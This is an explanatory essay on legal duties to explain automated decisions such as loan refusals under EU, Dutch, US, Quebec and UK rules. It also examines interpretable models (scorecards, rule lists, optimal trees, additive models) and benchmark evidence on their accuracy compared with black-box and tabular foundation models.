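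The specific explanation goes beyond what the Court suggested might be enough for CK. The loan applicant would learn how many points each of her figures had added or taken away. If she also knew that the score is the total of these points, she could calculate each weight by dividing the points by the figure. For a rule this simple, a good explanation of one decision reveals the whole model, so a lender that regards its weights as a trade secret would have reason to object. The authority accepts that secrecy, or a concrete risk that applicants will game the system, can justify a more limited explanation. But the organisation must still give one, and say that it has withheld something and why.

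According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade news site, the technical part of the authority's draft places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. Insightful models include small regression models, small decision trees and systems with few rules. In these models, a change in an input produces a proportionate change in the output, always in the same direction, and few factors interact. The authority's example predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. The loan rule would also easily count as insightful.

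Larger models of the same kinds and some neural networks are in the middle of the scale. Organisations can make these partly transparent with feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, or with counterfactual explanations. Models with many inputs whose effects vary in size and direction are at the opaque end. The authority knows of no technique that explains these well enough, and it wants organisations to check before using one whether they can meet their duty to explain. If the final version keeps this position, it would in effect rule out the most opaque models for fully automated decisions with serious consequences. It still wouldn't require simulable models, because organisations could use any model in the middle of the scale that they could explain.

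That may be difficult because the authority also has doubts about the techniques. It cites an interdisciplinary study which found that none of them yet explains a decision fully enough for the person affected to check it. Organisations may therefore have to add information. A company that relied on paragraph 62 and sent only a counterfactual would be taking a risk in the Netherlands.

Even so, a counterfactual can reveal possible discrimination. The draft mentions a Finnish man whose loan application was turned down automatically. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could hardly use this to improve his application, but it gave him strong grounds for alleging discrimination.

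The authority rejects outright the practice of asking a language model to explain its own decision, arguing that the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. Suppose a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation supports the answer but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it. Organisations that use language models to make decisions would need another source of explanations.

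The authority also wants plain wording. It advises against writing "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", for example, and would prefer the company to say that the loan amount mattered most. It also advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", following a ruling by an Amsterdam court.

Better letters help only people who know they can ask for them or know what to do next. In an April 2026 survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

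### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives a person a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that uses the system, not its developer, must give the explanation. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. These uses include hiring, school admissions, public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

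Wendehorst and Dorffner call Article 86 the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, partly to fill the gap that the GDPR leaves when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 applies when someone decides "on the basis of" a system's output, which they interpret as any use that could substantially influence the result. If a loan officer sees the score of 15, reads the file and then refuses the applicant, the lender would owe her an explanation under Article 86 even if it owed her none under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. They add that the SCHUFA ruling has since removed much of the need for a separate right.

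A counterfactual explanation alone might not satisfy Article 86. The applicant is entitled to know what part the system played, for example that the officer weighed the score against her bank statements. A counterfactual such as "savings of 10 would have been enough" leaves this out. The "main elements" of a decision are most naturally read as the factors that contributed most to it, so the article seems to require a causal explanation of the whole decision, including the human part.

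It is hard to say whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet, but on its face the article applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act to delay the rules on high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for systems in Annex III as 2 December 2027. But in the text that the Council of the European Union (2026) and the Parliament adopted, the delay affects only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendments didn't delay apply from 2 August 2026.

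This reading has two problems, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed some of the Act's rules, including those for classifying systems as high-risk. Someone claiming a right to an explanation could answer that Annex III already lists the uses in question, so there is little doubt about which systems the article covers.

The more serious difficulty is that the amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their designs change significantly from then on. Read literally, the exemption covers every Annex III system now in operation, since they all predate December 2027. On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026 but gives almost nobody an enforceable claim until the end of 2027. Even then, it would cover older systems only after a significant redesign, although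 systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, for instance as covering only the technical requirements for high-risk systems, but little in the wording supports that.

### Credit rules and the proposed change to Article 22

A refused borrower in the EU may not need Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers such a right. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the processing's logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision.

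Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the directive displaces Article 86 entirely for credit scoring, but Wendehorst and Dorffner list credit scoring among the uses that Article 86 covers. The words "only to the extent" suggest that Article 86 could still fill any gaps the directive leaves, though the two overlap so much that there may be few.

Górski is more concerned that explanations under any of these laws will not help consumers understand the decisions. Some companies tell people only that a black box was involved, while others present formulas and weights without connecting them to the person's situation. He would therefore interpret the right to an explanation as including a legal justification of the decision. An applicant who asks why debt should count at all would then get an answer. But this interpretation goes further than the Court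 of Justice did in CK's case, where it required the company only to describe the procedure it had applied.

The GDPR may also change. The amendments to the AI Act came from a larger package in which the European Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Dutch government warned in November 2025 that some of the package's changes went beyond streamlining and threatened core principles of data protection. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported in August that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

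### The United States

The main American duty is older and narrower. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving the completed application to do this. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

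Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that used a scoring system may give as reasons only factors that the system actually scored. It must include every principal factor, even one whose connection to credit isn't clear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. So the postcode lender would have to name the applicant's address, which might well prompt a discrimination claim. But a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived there long enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

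The result is a causal explanation that only names the factors behind the output. The loan applicant might get a letter that mentions her debt and her savings, depending on how the lender works out which reasons are principal. The letter could help her notice that the lender had recorded her debt wrongly. It wouldn't tell her how much either factor counted or what would have been enough to get the loan. Because the lender discloses so little about its model, trade secrets rarely become an issue.

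A lender that uses a black-box model still has to find out which factors mattered in its decisions. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, warned lenders that they couldn't excuse vague reasons by saying their models were too complicated to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. But the circular only interpreted Regulation B, which is still in force and makes no exception for complex models. A lender that can't identify its reasons still violates the regulation, though it may now worry less about enforcement.

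Colorado's statute SB 26-189 and California's regulations under its privacy law both apply from 1 January 2027. The California regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. If a person asks, the business will have to explain why it used the system, how the system processed their information, and how the output affected the decision. It can withhold trade secrets, and the regulations, unlike European law, don't require it to submit them to a court first. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law. People refused loans will therefore still depend mainly on Regulation B, and the new rules should matter more to people looking for jobs or housing.

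### Quebec and the United Kingdom

Quebec's privacy law for businesses is unusually specific. A business that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing must tell them so by the time it informs them of the decision. If they ask, it must also tell them what personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the principal factors and parameters that led to it. They can have incorrect information corrected and present their case to an employee who can review the decision. If "parameters" includes a model's weights, a loan applicant could obtain most of the lender's formula. A list of a neural network's weights would be too long to be useful, so a business using one would need another way to convey the principal factors.

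The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally automate significant decisions unless those decisions rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts can take CK's case into account when interpreting this right, but they aren't bound by it.

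None of these rules obliges anyone to use a simulable model, and none clearly requires a lender to predict how an applicant's own actions would affect her finances. For the rules whose content is described above, the position is roughly as follows:

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | Who can get it | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the automated decision, or a credit bureau whose score decides it | People who ask about a significant decision made solely by automated means | A causal explanation of the output in plain words; perhaps a counterfactual one |
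| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender | Consumers whose creditworthiness the lender assesses by automated processing | A causal explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | People who ask about a significant decision based on its output, though probably few before December 2027 | A causal explanation of the decision, including the system's role |
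| Regulation B | The lender | Refused credit applicants | The names of the main causes, without amounts |
| California | The business using the system | People who ask, from January 2027 | A causal explanation of how the system used their data and how the output affected the decision |
| Quebec | The business making the automated decision | People who ask | A causal explanation with the reasons, main factors and parameters |
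| United Kingdom | The organisation making the automated decision | People who ask about a significant automated decision | Much the same as under the GDPR, if the courts follow CK's case |

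## Models simple enough to follow by hand

A lender with a simulable model can meet most of these legal duties by describing the model and filling in the applicant's figures. The loan rule is a weighted sum, but other kinds of readable model can express patterns that a weighted sum can't. For some of these kinds, a computer can prove that no model of the same kind and size fits the past cases better.

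### Point scorecards

A scorecard awards whole-number points for each condition a person meets and converts the total into a risk. Burgess used one in early work on parole, giving prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed after release. Doctors have used the Apgar score to assess newborns since 1952. They also use the CHADS₂ score to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, adding one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke.

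In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) fitted the following card to credit records from the company FICO to predict whether a borrower will default.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate of 79 or less | +3 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or less | +3 more |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | +2 |
| Months since last credit check: 0 or less | +2 |
| Months since last credit check: missing (coded as −8) | −4 |

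Take a borrower with a risk estimate of 68 and 15 satisfactory accounts, whose last credit check was less than a month ago. Her estimate is below both thresholds and adds 6 points, her accounts add none and the credit check adds 2, so she has 8 points. The card comes with a table that gives a risk of 24.4% for 2 points, 50% for 5 and 75.5% for 8. Her predicted risk of default is therefore 75.5%. With an estimate of 75 she would have 5 points and a risk of 50%. The table follows, roughly, from this formula:

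risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 5)/2.66))

Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 1.46.

Working through the card also shows that a missing date takes 2 points off the total, because it is coded as −8, which is less than 0 and so meets both of the last two conditions. A lender might well ask why a gap in the records should make someone look safer. The external estimate, which supplies up to 6 of the 10 possible points, is itself a score calculated elsewhere. Even after checking the card's arithmetic, the borrower can't check that estimate unless whoever produced it explains it too.

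Traditionally, experts either chose the points themselves or fitted a regression and rounded its weights. Rounding can distort the rule. The loan rule weights income at 0.5, savings at 1 and debt at −0.5, and rounding income's weight gives either 0, which ignores income, or 1, which doubles its influence. Doubling the weights and the threshold first avoids this problem. The lender then approves if income + 2 × savings − debt is at least 40, and every decision stays the same.

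Real weights are rarely so neat, and there are infinitely many multipliers to try. The FasterRisk program first searches for a small set of inputs that predicts well, then collects other sets that predict almost as well. For each set, it tries a range of multipliers and rounds the weights one at a time, keeping the loss of fit small. It finishes within minutes and returns many cards, so a lender could pick one whose inputs it is willing to defend.

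Cruder rounding often does well enough, though. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) tests a recipe that selects up to ten inputs, fits a regression and rounds the weights to whole numbers between −3 and 3. Across 22 datasets, rounding cost less than one percentage point of AUC on average. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

### Rule lists

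One reads a rule list from the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, fitted such lists to the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A typical one predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
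2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The researchers compared these lists with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that requires answers to more than 130 questions. They fitted the lists ten times, each time holding back a tenth of the records for testing. On average, the lists were right in 66.5% of test cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, if a medium or high COMPAS score counts as a "yes". Results varied by about two percentage points from test to test, so the difference is too small to show that either was more accurate. Neither was very accurate, since predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

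Anyone can see what to object to in a list this short. A woman of 20 with three prior offences gets a "no", and a woman of 21 with the same record gets a "yes", a difference that is hard to defend in principle. Both the lists and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Outsiders couldn't trace the reason in COMPAS. For the lists, the reason may be that they use only age, sex and prior offences, and black defendants in these records tended to be younger and to have more prior offences.

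Angelino and colleagues fitted the lists with a program called CORELS, which looks for the list with the lowest value of

training error + λ × number of rules

Training error is the fraction of past cases that the list gets wrong, and λ is a small penalty that the user chooses. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. CORELS had about 122 candidate conditions from the Broward County data. These can form about 25 billion lists of five rules, and longer lists are far more numerous, so checking every list is impractical.

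CORELS uses branch and bound to avoid examining most lists. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 30% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.33. If a particular pair of rules alone misclassifies 32% of all cases, any list that begins with that pair has a total of at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. Later rules can't correct these mistakes, because they apply only to people the first two rules didn't cover. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with this pair. Once it has examined or discarded all possible lists, the best one it has found is provably optimal. It usually found that list within seconds and completed the proof within about ten minutes.

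The proof covers only past cases and lists made from the candidate conditions. It doesn't guarantee good predictions for new people, and another kind of model might do better.

### Sparse decision trees

Every rule list is also a lopsided decision tree. In a full tree, either answer to a question can lead to more questions. Programs usually grow trees greedily, picking whichever question best separates the cases at that point and then doing the same within each branch. But a question that separates the cases poorly at first may still be the best one to start with, because it makes later questions useful. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which the best possible tree beat the greedy one by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets.

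Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, search for the best tree with a program called GOSDT. In its basic form it minimises

training error + λ × number of leaves

where the leaves are the endpoints at which the tree gives an answer. For each group of cases that a series of questions could pick out, GOSDT keeps track of two costs. One is a cost it already knows how to achieve, for example by asking nothing more and giving everyone in the group the commoner answer. The other is a cost that no tree can beat. If two people have identical data but different outcomes, for instance, any tree must get one of them wrong.

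Suppose GOSDT has established that asking about income first can bring the total down to 0.25, while asking about savings first can't bring it below 0.27. Savings can't be the best first question, so GOSDT doesn't need to find the best tree that starts with it. As the search continues, the lowest total found so far for the full set of cases and the lowest total still possible move closer together. When they meet, GOSDT has proved that its tree is the best. If the user stops the search early, the remaining gap is the most the tree's total could be improved.

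GOSDT can handle tens of thousands of cases, but it works best with a small or medium number of inputs, because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Babbar and colleagues search thoroughly only near the top of the tree, where mistakes matter most, and grow the rest greedily. This is over 100 times faster and loses almost no accuracy, but it can't prove that no better tree exists.

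Some simple rules are hard to express as decision trees. In the loan rule, an extra thousand of savings makes up for two thousand of debt, whatever the amounts. A tree can only test whether savings or debt is above some threshold, so it would need a long series of tests to approximate a rule that fits on one line.

### Additive models

An additive model is still a sum, but it replaces each weight with a curve:

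f(x) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant, xⱼ is the person's value for input j, and the curve fⱼ shows how much each possible value adds or takes away. In the loan rule every curve is a straight line. An additive model could also have a debt curve that stays flat up to 10 and then falls.

The last sum covers a few chosen pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. The predicted risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A coloured grid with age on one side and cancer on the other can show this pattern, which no sum of separate curves for age and cancer can express.

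Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are additive models that a computer fits in many small steps, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes. For a lender's data, the program might start by predicting the same value for everyone. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors using income alone, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the predictions. It does the same with savings and then debt, and repeats the cycle many times. The income trees add up to the income curve. According to *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced EBMs, the steps are small enough that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The program also repeats the fitting on random resamples of the data and averages the results. In the pneumonia study, the variation between these runs gave rough error bars for each curve.

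Once the model has a curve for each input, an algorithm called FAST ranks the possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and the model includes the most useful pairs. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, which makes 1,035 possible pairs, and Caruana and colleagues kept ten.

### How large a model people can follow

A model in any of these formats can still be too large for a person to work through. A linear model with 200 inputs takes 200 multiplications and 199 additions. Someone who makes an error in 1% of operations would complete the loan rule's five operations correctly 95% of the time, but all 399 less than 2% of the time. Developers can shrink such a model with a fitting method that sets many weights to zero (*Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2020), and they can prune a deep tree.

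A deep decision tree may be practical to follow by hand for one applicant but not for another. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a tree in which one set of inputs takes 5 levels and 17 basic operations to reach an answer, while another takes 10 levels and 32 operations.

Additive models can grow much larger before they stop being useful, because people can inspect the curves one at a time. The pneumonia model has 56 terms. A doctor could look through all the graphs in an afternoon, but to predict one patient's risk she would have to read off 56 values, add them up and convert the sum into a probability. Caruana and colleagues also built a model for hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the risk. They still call the model intelligible,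 though it is not simulable.

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes fitting a full EBM, then letting an expert remove or add terms, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

Nobody has established how many rules or terms people can handle, and the published limits vary widely:

- *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) allows a linear model two variables and a tree two levels of questions, but offers no measurements in support.
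- *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) suggests that lists become daunting beyond about ten rules.
- In the user studies behind *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), experts looked at no more than one or two features at once.

In most experiments, larger models were harder to use. Slack and colleagues found that people made more mistakes as the number of operations rose, although earlier studies by Lage and colleagues found that complexity slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate. Factors other than size also matter. Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret, but preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) questions whether people prefer shorter rules, since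 a longer rule may give more convincing reasons.

A limit of about ten short rules therefore seems reasonable for a list that people are meant to understand as a whole, but it would be a poor legal definition. A regulator who wanted simulable models could instead set a task and a time limit, and require lenders to show that ordinary applicants can get the right answer in that time.

### What reading the pneumonia model revealed

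A model that people can read may still mislead them about causes. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but a less accurate rule-based model contained the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and attributed it to the aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, that asthma patients received.

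The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

When Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the records of 9,847 of these patients, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original team hadn't noticed. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently recorded every normal reading as 0. A doctor can fix a faulty term by deleting it or redrawing its curve, without changing the others.

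Reading the model couldn't show why asthma appeared to help, because none of its 46 inputs recorded the treatment patients later received. The explanation had to come from the doctors. The records also aren't enough to determine how high to redraw the curve, because they mainly show outcomes for patients with asthma who received intensive care.

People also tend to investigate only the curves that surprise them. Cancer raised the predicted risk, as expected. But if cancer patients also received extra care, the curve would understate the danger of sending them home and still look sensible. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of the curves causally, because adding or removing an input and refitting the model would change the other curves.

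Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit is about to change that care, so it needs to know what would happen without it.

The same caution applies to the credit scorecard. A borrower with 12 satisfactory accounts could open another and lose 2 points once it counted as satisfactory. The card doesn't show whether this would make her more likely to repay. The application might trigger a credit check, which would add the 2 points back for a while.

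## What simple models cost in accuracy

A lender has little excuse for using a black box if a rule that applicants can check predicts repayment just as well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that such a rule usually exists, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim covers structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or the number of prior offences. When such data are well prepared, she writes, neural networks and boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list.

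Her evidence comes partly from her own projects. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. She had also worked in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman was probably thinking only of linear models and of trees from a greedy program released in 1984. Computers can now find better trees, and additive models can follow curves that a straight line misses.

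This reply narrows her claim. In 2018 she listed logistic regression among the simple models that often do as well as complex ones. By 2025 she considered linear models too simple for many problems. She still wants models that fit on a sheet of paper, but some additive models, like the one for pneumonia, are too large to work through by hand. So even if interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, those small enough to simulate by hand may not be.

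### Why one of many good models may be simple

Breiman also noticed that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some class that satisfies

error(f) ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the lender's best model gets 20% of past cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 21% wrong.

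Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019) that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose the most accurate formula for the lender's records had weights of 0.4873, 1.0312 and −0.5069. The loan rule's weights of 0.5, 1 and −0.5 would lead to the same decision for nearly everyone, so the rule would probably be in the set too.

The chance that a class contains a simple model that is good enough depends heavily on how many of its models are good enough. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 526 are simple and scattered at random. If 1,000 of the 100,000 are good enough, the chance that no simple model is among them is only about half a percent. If just 100 are good enough, that chance rises to about 59%, and the class would need roughly 5,156 simple models to bring it back to half a percent.

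Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that simple models aren't scattered at random. Their more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple one close to it, and that models with similar outputs have similar errors. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, a second job might help people with large debts to repay but be a sign of trouble in people with small ones. A weighted sum gives the second job a single weight, so it will be wrong about one group or the other, even if many complex models are right about both. A tree could handle the pattern by splitting first on debt size and then on whether the person has a second job.

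The theorem also uses "simple" in a technical sense, to mean that a model comes from a smaller or less flexible class, such as polynomials of a lower degree. Such a model could still have hundreds of terms. A lender also cannot check in advance that the theorem applies, because most of the relevant assumptions are hard to verify. As a practical test, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard algorithms on the data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

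### How noise helps simple models

Two borrowers with identical applications can turn out differently because one of them loses her job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this kind of randomness in outcomes explains why simple models so often do well. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from one sample of cases to another.
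2. A model's performance on past cases then becomes a worse guide to its performance on new ones, since a flexible model fits the accidents in its data.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-back cases notices the problem and switches to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

They support the last step with results from 19 datasets and a proof for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also added noise to four real datasets and found that the best tree depth fell as the noise increased.

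Noise also shrinks the differences in accuracy between models. Suppose one model would be right 95% of the time and another 90% if outcomes were fully predictable. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the models will be right 68% and 66% of the time, so the gap shrinks from five points to two.

The argument for simple models is weaker for a lender with millions of records. The main term in the researchers' bound on overfitting shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a large lender can fit a complex model without overfitting. The amount of noise also depends on what data the lender has. If it could see applicants' bank transactions, some defaults that had looked random would become predictable, and a complex model might find patterns in the transactions that a simple one would miss.

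### What the benchmarks show

The January 2026 study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, counting four of the methods twice because they were tested on two kinds of task. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting an amount, additive models called EBMs ranked first and linear models did poorly. On the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, EBMs had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods overlapped too much to rank. The researchers also couldn't predict which method would do best from features of a dataset such as its size.

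Most lending decisions are yes-or-no, so a lender that has already decided to use an interpretable method may lose little accuracy by choosing a more readable one. The provably optimal trees in the study were much smaller than greedy ones and nearly as accurate, though they took about 100 times as long to fit. But the study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable methods lose compared with them.

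*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared both kinds of model on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights every category equally, however rare.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Personal income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
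| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression is nearly as accurate as boosted trees on the credit data but much less accurate on forest cover and cars, where a decision tree closes most of the gap. A company that tried only logistic regression might wrongly conclude that no simple model would work. The three datasets with the largest gaps all have more than two categories, which makes them less relevant to lending. Boosted trees beat both simple models on every dataset. Some of the simple models also aren't simulable in practice, since the spam data has 57 numerical inputs.

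Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, comes closer to the accuracy of boosted trees and slightly beats them on the bank data. It is a neural network whose final step is a weighted sum of learned features, which a separate program describes with short rules. An average decision involves 19 active features on the credit data and 115 on the forest cover data. The rules are also incomplete. In the income data, the rule for one feature covers 76% of the people who strongly activate it, and the rule for another covers only 24%. Someone who had only the rules couldn't reproduce the model's output, so XNNTab isn't simulable.

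### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees are often no longer the most accurate black box. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, found that they were still strong but tabular foundation models excelled on smaller datasets. TabPFN, the first well-known model of this kind, is a neural network trained on millions of synthetic tables. A lender can give it the records of past borrowers and a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), TabArena now has 51 datasets and covers newer models such as TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2.

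Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested many of these methods on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Collection | Logistic regression | EBM | Boosted trees (CatBoost) | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
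| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were among the best black-box models when she made it. EBMs trail them by at most two points and are marginally ahead on one collection. But EBMs trail TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and logistic regression trails it by 5.9 to 10.8.

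Eisenberg and colleagues gave each method at most 1,600 training cases, which probably favours foundation models. A large lender has far more cases, so its accuracy gap might be smaller. The result still counts against the argument from noise, according to which analysts should favour simple models when data are scarce and noisy. Foundation models may be an exception because they learn what tables tend to look like before they are given any of the lender's records, so they don't have to learn everything from a small sample.

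### Whether an inspectable foundation model is simulable

Some researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of foundation models while making the last step of each prediction readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, do this with a method called KernelICL. They take the foundation model TabICL and replace its final stage with a weighted average of past outcomes:

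predicted chance of repayment = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i repaid and 0 if not, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The network represents every borrower as a list of 512 numbers, and past borrowers whose lists are more similar to the applicant's get more weight. With five equally weighted past borrowers, four of whom repaid, the applicant's predicted chance of repaying would be 80%.

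On 55 datasets, the best version of KernelICL was 82.88% accurate, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for an ensemble that averages 32 variations of its input. But the most accurate versions of KernelICL spread their weights over the equivalent of 12% to 29% of the past cases. With 10,000 past borrowers, that is 1,200 to 2,900 people per prediction, far more than anyone would examine. With only five neighbours, accuracy fell to 81.28%.

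In Eisenberg and colleagues' own tests, KernelICL trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points. TabICLv2 is newer than the model KernelICL is built on, so the larger gap doesn't refute the original result.

Even the five-neighbour version isn't simulable. A person can average five outcomes but can't work out by hand why the network selected those five people, and that selection determines the prediction. The selection also accounts for much of the accuracy. Miftachov and colleagues found that KernelICL was about five points more accurate than an ordinary nearest-neighbour method that used a similar number of cases but measured similarity on the original inputs.

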